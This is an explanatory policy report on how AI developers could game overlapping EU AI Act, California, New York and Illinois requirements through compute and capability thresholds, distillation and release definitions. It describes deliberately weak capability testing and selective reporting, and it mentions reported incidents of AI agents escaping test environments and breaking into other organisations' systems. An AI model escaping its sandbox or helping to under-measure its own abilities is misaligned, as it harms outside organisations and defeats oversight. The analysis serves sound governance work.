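# How AI developers game overlapping evaluation, reporting and release requirements

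## Which requirements apply at once, and what it means to game them

A developer of advanced AI models tests them for dangerous abilities, reports what the tests find and meets certain conditions before release. Until 2025, the large developers did most of this because they had promised to. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have laws on this in force, similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, and six American companies have signed a set of commitments at the White House. The developers' own policies also still apply. A *requirement* is any rule on testing, reporting or releasing a model that a developer has reason to meet, whether it comes from a law, a signed commitment or the developer's own policy.

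These requirements overlap, but each has its own *trigger*, the fact that makes a duty apply, and they differ in dates, definitions and enforcers. A developer subject to all of them can save a lot of work by choosing where to focus. Some of this is harmless, such as using one document to satisfy two regulators. It becomes *gaming* when the developer meets the wording or the measure of a requirement in a way that defeats its purpose.

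### What a large developer faces in December 2026

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that it does once its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, passes 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model on other grounds. *Article 52* in the same edition gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the capabilities condition, or after it becomes clear that the model will. The developer may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the classification stands if that argument fails.

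All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons. Providers can show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, applies only to providers whose models carry systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as a small number. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's company signed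 only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing, though the Act's duties still apply to it.

The EU duties on model providers began in 2025, but the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training content. If the answers fall short, the Office can evaluate a model itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale in the EU.

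It is unclear whether any case has moved past that stage. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps within the month. The cause is a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

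In the United States, the main requirements come from state laws. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply to large frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that the draft put broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity", and a later amendment aligned it with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois copied California's compute and revenue tests into SB 315, the Illinois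 General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and added a yearly outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, since developers will sell the same models everywhere.

The federal government has added commitments but no law. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of control: the developer's own monitoring, an internal team to check that monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in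 *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), reads it as corporate self-policing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that have since been added to the accord.

The last set of requirements comes from the developer's own *safety framework*, its published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model shows them. A framework usually contains *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and sets a penalty for failing to comply, but it lets each developer decide what its thresholds are.

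| Requirement | What switches it on | What the developer must do | Who enforces it, and from when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Offering a general-purpose model; heavier duties for systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise training content; for systemic risk, also notify the Commission and address large-scale harms | AI Office, since 2 August 2026; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | European Commission, Mondaq |
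| EU Code of Practice | Signature | Follow the chapters it signed, as a way to show compliance with the Act | No separate penalty; the AI Office enforces the Act behind it | Soares |
| California SB 53 | Training a model above 10^26 operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents, send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Attorney General, since 1 January 2026; up to $1 million per violation | AGORA |
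| New York RAISE Act | Tests aligned with California's | Transparency duties close to California's | Attorney General, from January 2027; up to $1 million per violation | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same compute and revenue tests as California | File a disclosure statement from January 2027; publish and follow a framework and hire an outside auditor from January 2028 | Attorney General, with the state emergency agency handling disclosure statements; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Illinois General Assembly |
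| White House Accord | Signature | Set up the four layers of control | No legal enforcer; internal team and auditor due by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | CNA |
| Own safety framework | A test result at a capability threshold | Apply the safeguards it promised, often before release | The developer; for large developers also California's Attorney General, since January 2026 | AGORA |

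The New York dates and penalties in the table come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the California start date comes from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

The row on capability thresholds differs from the rest. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and it knows whether it has signed a commitment. But it finds out whether a model reaches a capability threshold late, when launch may be weeks away, and from tests it usually runs itself against a threshold it set itself.

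### The binding requirement

Facing seven requirements does not mean feeling all seven. Economists have a standard way to say which of them matters. Suppose a developer picks a plan *x* (how many people write each report, when the model goes on sale) so as to keep its cost *C(x)* as low as possible. Requirement number *i* demands a level *r_i* of something, and the plan delivers *g_i(x)* of it. The developer's problem is then:

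minimise *C(x)*, subject to *g_i(x) ≥ r_i* for every *i*.

The usual method folds the limits into the cost, giving each limit a *multiplier* λ_i that is zero or positive:

*L = C(x) − Σ λ_i [g_i(x) − r_i]*

At the cheapest permitted plan, *x\**, the following holds for every requirement:

*λ_i [g_i(x\*) − r_i] = 0*

A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so either the developer meets the requirement exactly or the multiplier is zero. For small changes and smooth costs, the multiplier equals the money the developer would save per unit of relaxing that requirement. A requirement that the plan meets with room to spare has a multiplier of zero, because relaxing it changes nothing. The *binding requirement* is the one that limits what the developer does, so relaxing it would save money or time, while relaxing the others would not.

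The state deadlines for reporting incidents are a real example of slack. A developer that reports every serious incident within the 72 hours Illinois will allow would gain little if California extended its deadline from 15 days to 20.

Every number in this worked example is invented. A developer has finished testing a model and wants to sell it. It must write two reports, one taking 15 staff days and the other 20. A separate team of five writes each report, so they are ready on day 3 and day 4. The product (servers, billing, customer support) will be ready on day 10. If the tests show that the model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer's framework requires new safeguards, which delay the release by 60 days, to day 70. Each day of delay costs $1 million in lost sales.

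Say the model has crossed the threshold. Release happens on day 70. Cutting the longer report from 20 staff days to 15 would finish it on day 3 instead of day 4, and the model would still go on sale on day 70. In lost sales the multiplier on both reports is zero. Cutting the safeguard work by one day saves $1 million, so that is the multiplier on the threshold. (Wages blur this a little. At $1,000 a staff day the reports cost $35,000, and a shorter report does save wages. It saves a thousandth as much per day.)

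The incentive is stronger than the multiplier suggests, because a threshold is either crossed or not. Cutting one day of safeguard work is worth $1 million, but a test result just under the threshold removes all 60 days and is worth $60 million. If the threshold is a score of 50 and the model scores 52, the developer would save that $60 million by getting the score below 50. Any effort to influence results will therefore focus on staying under the threshold, through the choice of test, how hard the testers work to draw out the model's full ability, which version of the model they test, and what the framework means by "crossed".

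Now suppose a legislature doubles the length of both reports. They take 30 and 40 staff days and are ready on days 6 and 8. This adds $35,000 in wages whether or not the model crosses the threshold. A model under the threshold still goes on sale on day 10 and a model over it on day 70, so staying under it is still worth $60 million. Longer reports would reduce that incentive only if they also delayed models under the threshold. If a report took 350 staff days, it would be ready on day 70, and crossing the threshold would add no further delay.

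Penalties could remove some of the incentive to game the requirements, depending on which law imposes them. SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation equals the cost of one day of delay in the example. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which for a turnover of €10 billion (also an invented figure) is €300 million, several times the cost of the whole delay. But a penalty only matters if the developer committed a breach and someone can show it.

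The calculation shows where developers are under pressure, but it isn't evidence that any of them give way. The same $60 million is a reason to build safeguards faster, to start them before the test results are in, or to train the model without the dangerous ability, all of which the framework is meant to encourage. A developer may also consider things the example leaves out, such as the harm a bad release would do, the loss of its customers' trust, or the resignation of the people who wrote the framework. If those matter enough to the developer, a false result just under the threshold also looks unattractive.

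### Violation, avoision, gaming and honest revision

People who discuss these cases tend to mix up quite different accusations. Keeping the invented developer in mind helps to tell them apart.

A **violation** is a breach of the requirement as written, for example when a model scores 52 and the developer publishes 48. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it also bars large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

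**Avoision** is conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, which keeps to the letter of a law but runs against its intent. The word blends "avoidance" and "evasion" and comes from arguments about tax. Under SB 53's revenue test, for example, a company that has trained a frontier model and is on track for revenue of $510 million this year could put off a large sale from December to January, come in under $500 million, and escape the large developer's duties for the following year. The legislature wrote that it wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, and this company is not one of them. Splitting the company in two would not work, since the law counts affiliates together. Delaying the sale counts as avoision because it is unclear whether a court would accept it.

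**Gaming** is wider in one respect, since it covers requirements that are not laws. For example, the developer's framework calls for a test of dangerous ability. The testers run it, but they give the model few attempts and none of the tools a determined user would give it, and it scores 48. This satisfies the framework's wording but not its purpose, which is to learn what the model can do in the wrong hands. It is gaming even if no law backs the framework. Where a law does, as in California, the same conduct may also be avoision, or a plain violation if the framework promised a more thorough test.

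**Honest revision** means changing a bad rule because it is bad. Perhaps the test turns out to reward trivia found in any textbook, so a score of 52 doesn't measure danger. A careful developer should replace it. SB 53 lets a large developer modify its framework, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Legislators also revise their rules. New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, the AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when technology makes that necessary, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier developer. Using an exception that the law provides is not gaming either. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, for example, a company can tell the Commission why its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject its reasons.

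Gaming and honest revision can look identical from outside. In both, a developer with an inconvenient result softens a rule and explains why, and the 30-day notice in SB 53 includes that explanation either way. The difference is whether the new rule serves the purpose better than the old one did, which the notice alone doesn't establish.

### Goodhart's law, and what would count as evidence

The problem is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops measuring well when people use it as a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns in the money supply tended to break down once the authorities tried to use them to guide policy. A test score is evidence of a model's abilities as long as nobody has much reason to care about the score. If $60 million depends on which side of 50 the score falls, the score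 also starts to reflect the incentive to get the money.

This can happen without any false statement. Suppose repeated runs of the invented test on the same model scatter around its true score of 52 with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the reported score will average about 48.5 (for normally distributed noise, the lowest of five draws averages about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean). Choosing the lowest run puts the average reported score below the bar, although every run took place and the model is as capable as before.

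The same five runs could also be innocent. An early run may have crashed, another may have used the wrong settings, and the team may have sincerely trusted the one that came out low. So a low score alone is poor evidence of whether the team was gaming the evaluation.

Dates are better evidence of gaming. A developer that fixes its method before seeing any results cannot have chosen the method to fit them, but one that changes a definition the week after a bad result needs to explain why. Outsiders can check this by comparing dated versions of a framework, though only for the parts the developer publishes.

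It also matters whether the choices consistently favour the developer, because haste and confusion should sometimes cost it money. If six separate judgement calls all came out in its favour, and each could as easily have gone the other way, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 64. Real judgement calls are seldom so independent (one overworked team can make the same mistake six times), so the pattern is weaker evidence of gaming than that figure suggests. A better test is whether the developer read the rule the same way in a case where that reading hurt it. If it did, the charge of gaming is much weaker.

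The best approach is to measure directly whether the requirement's purpose was met. An outside tester can repeat the test with more effort, or observers can see what the model is able to do after release. A large gap between these findings and the reported result shows that the measure failed, but not whether anyone meant it to fail. Establishing intent requires the reasons people wrote down at the time.

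The companies hold most of those records. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the full version for five years. The law also protects employees responsible for managing safety risks if they report violations to the Attorney General. The AI Office can demand documents. Outsiders will have no statutory right to see the unredacted versions until the Illinois audits begin in 2028. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, these are the first such audits that any American law has required.

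## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

A developer can predict a model's training compute before training starts, so it could plan the model to stay just under a legal threshold. The benefit would depend on which threshold the model avoids and on what the regulator counts as training.

### The thresholds

The EU uses its lowest threshold to judge whether its duties for general-purpose models apply. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because it is roughly the compute used to train a model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a large amount of data. The test is only indicative, so a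 chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP doesn't count because it does one thing, and a model below 10^23 FLOP does count if it is broadly capable. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 FLOP as the current figure in July 2026.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, and that period can begin before training does, because the Commission expects developers to estimate compute before the main run. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep checking, since later training can bring the model above it.

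The threshold in California, New York and Illinois is ten times higher, at 10^26, and most duties there also depend on the $500 million revenue test. Europe's compute thresholds have no revenue test.

A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is subject to Europe's heaviest duties but none of the American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 falls in this range, at about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

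### What the Commission counts

A developer may estimate compute from the hardware or from the model. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. For most large language models there is a shortcut:

*C ≈ 6 × P × D*

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a little under the lowest threshold.

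For the 10^25 threshold, the general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning, the later and usually smaller stage of training that adapts a model to particular uses. It also includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discarded. If a model generated 100 samples and the developer kept the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety tests doesn't count, nor does compute for experiments that contributed only to the researchers' knowledge.

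The compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count either if anyone can download the data, because the Commission thinks it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. In principle, a developer could lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, though its competitors could then use it too.

A more important exclusion applies to *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent". The developer need not count the compute used to train the parent.

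If a developer trains its own model further, before or after release, the result is still the same model and the original duties still apply. If an outside firm modifies the model, the European Commission treats that firm as the provider of a new model only when the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A firm treated as a new provider has duties only for its modification.

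The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a parent model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and distils a student from it with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. An outside firm then uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify one of the two models.

| Case | EU, 10^23 | EU, 10^25 | American states, 10^26 |
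|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, 5 × 10^25 | Over: general-purpose | Over: presumed systemic risk | Under |
| Student, 8 × 10^24 | Over: general-purpose | Under on its own count, but doubtful | Under |
| Outside firm modifies the parent | 6% of the parent's compute, so the firm has no provider duties | Same | Under |
| Outside firm modifies the student | 37.5% of the student's compute, so the firm becomes a provider | Depends on how the Commission classes the student | Under |

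The student is the difficult case, first because its count of 8 × 10^24 FLOP may be incomplete. If the parent generated private training data for it, the compute used to generate that data also counts. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, a third of what training on one takes, so a parent with 400 billion parameters would use about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Generating 2.5 trillion tokens, including any later discarded, would add 2 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the student's total to 10^25.

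The Commission also allows a developer's best estimate of training compute to be off by up to 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25.

It is also unclear whether the student counts as a separate model. The Commission names distillation as one of the techniques that blur the boundaries of a model, so it defines "model" broadly to include anything the developer does downstream of the large pre-training run. Under that definition, the parent's systemic-risk duties extend to the company's own student. But the Commission also leaves the parent's compute out of a distilled model's total, which would make little difference if the student always shared the parent's status. A student that needs 8 × 10^24 FLOP has also arguably had a large pre-training run of its own. A rival company that distilled the same student would have a better case for calling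 it a new model.

The outside firm's duties are therefore uncertain too. If the student is a new model, the firm has spent more than a third of the student's 8 × 10^24 FLOP and takes on the ordinary duties of a provider. If the student is part of the parent and the compute of both counts, the firm has no provider duties, because it has spent less than 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the combined 5.8 × 10^25. If the student inherits the parent's status but only its own compute counts, the firm becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. The guidelines don't settle which of these readings is right.

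A firm that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other model. For the parent, that lowers the threshold from 1.7 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24, and the firm's 3 × 10^24 still falls just below it. A firm that used 4 × 10^24 would count as a provider only if it couldn't estimate the parent's compute, so it has a good reason to try to estimate it. When the AI Office first proposed a one-third test for models with systemic risk, it assumed that no existing modification was large enough to meet it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

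The American laws have no one-third rule. New York's law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of computing power, which suggests that it doesn't cover a firm that lightly modifies someone else's model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) still advises firms that fine-tune frontier models to check whether they are covered.

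A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be subject to the European rules, because the Act's capability test and the Commission's power to designate models apply regardless of compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10^24 FLOP. Developers must notify the Commission of models over the threshold, but the Commission would have to find a capable student model under the threshold on its own.

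### The distillation clause New York dropped

For a few months, New York law addressed distillation more directly. The RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model. The National Law Review describes knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the clause applied when the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

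The student model in the example would have met that cost test. By the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, 8 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 4.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $9 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. If its parent model had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the student would have counted as a frontier model under New York law.

Cooley reports that the amendment Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed the clause and the $100 million cost test. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original article with a new one. The new definition of a frontier model counts the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", but does not mention distillation.

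A company can therefore train a parent model with more than 10^26 operations, keep it in-house and sell only a student model distilled from it. The parent is still a frontier model, but the student counts as one only if distillation is a material modification of the parent. A developer could argue that it trained a new model instead of modifying the parent. New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the amended law, so it may have to take a position on this.

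According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text. The clause was deleted along with most of the old definitions, and Cooley gives no separate reason for its removal. There is little basis for calling the deletion a loophole that developers won for themselves, though the effect on distilled models is the same whether or not they did.

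### Loopholes and proposed repairs

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) has the most detailed list of ways around a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos looked at techniques that save training compute without losing capability, and checked them against the AI Act and a since-revoked American executive order that set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations.

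Fine-tuning was the simplest way around the threshold. The order didn't make clear whether fine-tuning compute counted, so a developer with a model at 9 × 10^25 operations could have added 5 × 10^25 of further training and argued that neither part crossed the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it passes 15% of the original compute, because at around that level performance rose by about 2%, a statistically significant amount. California's law and New York's, which follows it nearly word for word, now count all fine-tuning, so this developer's total of 1.4 × 10^26 would be over the threshold.

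They proposed assuming that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model reduce the training compute needed by up to a factor of ten. The student in the example would then count as 8 × 10^25, well over the European threshold. They were particularly concerned about a parent that is itself under the threshold, since then neither model is covered. The Commission's guidelines, published five months later, instead leave out the parent's compute.

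They also considered *model expansion*, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. They estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of training compute. At the top of that range, a developer could use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that would otherwise take 2.1 × 10^25.

Their last loophole is *inference*, the computing a model does when it answers. A developer can train a model less and let it work longer on each question. By their estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual per answer can make up for about 100 times less training, within limits. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the AI Act's threshold still ignores inference. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raised a related worry about reasoning models, which gain much of their ability after pre-training. The Commission's counting rule partly addresses this, since it includes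 the extra training but not inference. Inference would be awkward to count because users choose how long a model works on a question, often after release, so the same model could be over the threshold for some customers but not others.

These estimates of the compute saved by distillation are rough, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind them were not designed to measure it. A regulator that multiplied every distilled model's training compute by ten would bring many student models under the rules even though distillation had saved them far less.

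Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, took a wider view and asked how firms might practise avoision on the AI Act as a whole. They sort the possibilities into three tiers:

- **Scope.** The firm keeps its product outside the Act altogether, for instance by having a human pass on an AI system's advice so that the system is arguably not autonomous. Their precedent is from farming: when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to get similar crops that were not legally "genetically modified".
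- **Exemptions.** The firm claims an exception meant for others, such as the ones for research or open-source models. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption from the whaling rules.
- **Categories.** The firm accepts that the Act applies but fits itself into a lighter class. Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck, which had easier environmental rules.

Under this scheme, training a model to stay under 10^25 is avoision by category, and staying under 10^23 is avoision by scope. Distillation resembles the seed case because a different technique gives a similar product that the definition may not cover. These are predictions, however. Yew and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was little documentation of firms doing any of this under the Act, so they drew on precedents involving seeds, whales and cars. Those precedents show that firms in other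 industries look for such openings, but they are not evidence of how often AI developers use them.

### Has any developer sized a model to fit?

There is no documented case so far of a developer gaming the training-compute thresholds. Some prominent models have used less training compute than their predecessors, a trend that has ordinary explanations, though it looks suggestive.

The best-known example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025 and which used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch's estimates. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the reasons offered by analysts and former staff, and regulation isn't among them. Continuing the earlier growth in training compute would have meant a run of about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch estimated that this would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company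 also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Training models to reason gave comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

The dates also make a legal motive less likely. No American law with a 10^26 threshold was in force that summer. The European threshold did apply, but OpenAI had other models above it and signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. A developer in that position has to set up compliance processes anyway, so keeping one more model under 10^25 saves it relatively little. The incentive should be stronger for a smaller company that could keep all its models under the threshold.

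Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, the smaller versions of OpenAI's reasoning models, were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. But developers would want to sell small models even if there were no thresholds, because they are cheaper to run.

If developers were limiting training compute to stay under the threshold, an unusual number of models should fall just below 10^25. Outsiders can't check this reliably because many developers don't publish their compute. Epoch's estimates from models' test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, too imprecise to distinguish 9 × 10^24 from 1.1 × 10^25. Regulators may not do much better. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking the compute that developers report, or of detecting distillation used to get around a threshold. The lack of a known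 case is therefore weak evidence that nobody has gamed a threshold.

The total counts at least show no general retreat below the thresholds:

- **Above 10^23:** at least 324 models by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).
- **Above 10^25:** 33 models on Epoch AI's named list, with 22 more that it couldn't rule out. The list stops in mid-2025, so it undercounts. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months.
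- **Above 10^26:** two on the same list, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 10 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 as plausible extremes.

The 2026 figures are forecasts that extend past trends, so they can't show whether some developers have started to limit their training compute. They do suggest that any who have are a minority.

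### Why keep compute at all

A major advantage of compute over capability tests as a trigger is that the developer knows it early enough to notify a regulator before the model exists. Compute is also a single number that a company can calculate without hiring evaluators, and a compute threshold spares the many small developers who will never come near 10^25 FLOP. The thresholds rely on the tendency of more compute to produce more capable models. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability but still considers it the most suitable one for now.

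Training compute is a poor final test of which models are dangerous, though. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Pinsent Masons that many models were probably over the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. The threshold can therefore cover ordinary models that happen to be large and miss efficient ones that are dangerous. Moving it can fix only one of these errors at a time. This is a reason to use compute as a first filter, with some way to exempt harmless models and add capable ones. The AI Act has both on paper, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

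Several governments would rather change the threshold. France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. This isn't gaming, since the threshold dates from 2023 and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028, which is hard to reconcile with a category meant for the most advanced models. But more distilled models could stay below a higher threshold, so regulators would have to rely more on the capability criteria. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, according to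 LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

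## When release duties begin: previews, limited access and internal use

Training compute mostly determines which models a law covers, but when a developer must report usually depends on the model's release. Developers have a lot of control over how a release happens. They may give the model to employees first, then to selected partners, then to the public under a label such as "preview" or "experimental", and only later to everyone on ordinary commercial terms. A developer that wants more time to report can say that it has not really released the model yet.

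The report is usually a *system card*, which the developer publishes with the release to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Google calls its version a model card.

### What the texts count as a release

In July 2023, Google and several other leading developers signed voluntary commitments at the White House. In the text of the commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), they promise to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The text doesn't define "significant" and sets no deadline. The scope covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

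It is unclear whether that frontier moves. If it stays where it was in July 2023, most large models since then need a report. If it moves, a model needs a report only when it beats every other available model. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so a developer could now argue that newer laws have replaced them.

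Around the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed a second set of commitments, published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promise to assess risks "before deploying that model or system" and to "publicly report model or system capabilities". These commitments cover more than the 2023 ones because they include models that only match the most advanced ones, and they don't limit reporting to "significant" releases. But the text doesn't define deployment or set a date for public reporting.

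In the EU, release duties begin with "placing on the market", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as "the first making available" of a model on the EU market. Making available means supplying the model "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. Access through a programming interface, cloud service, web chatbot or phone app can count, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The definition doesn't depend on what the developer calls the release, so a free "experimental" chatbot from a company that sells AI should count.

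In Europe, an early release date can help a developer. Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer launching a model in July 2025 would therefore have gained by calling the launch a release under EU rules and an experiment under its voluntary commitments. Doing both would make it hard to believe that the developer was reading either text in good faith.

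Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must also give the AI Office a detailed Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows them to deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith. In that case, they must supply an interim report without delay, including their justification for accepting the model's risks. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They need not publish one for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

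*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish its report no later than when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law defines deployment as making a frontier model "available to a third party" to use, change, copy or build into other software. It excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", but has no exception for previews.

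The weak point in California is the term "substantially modified", because each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides when a modification is large enough. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington think tank, raised this problem in its 2025 comments on a draft report to California. Developers increasingly release frequent small updates, none of which seems to need a system card, though together they can change a model considerably. CDT suggested that developers also update their reports at regular intervals. Under the EU Code, signatories must update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, still counts as similarly safe or safer, or will have a more capable successor within a month. SB 53 requires a yearly review of the framework but no regular update of the reports on individual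 models.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

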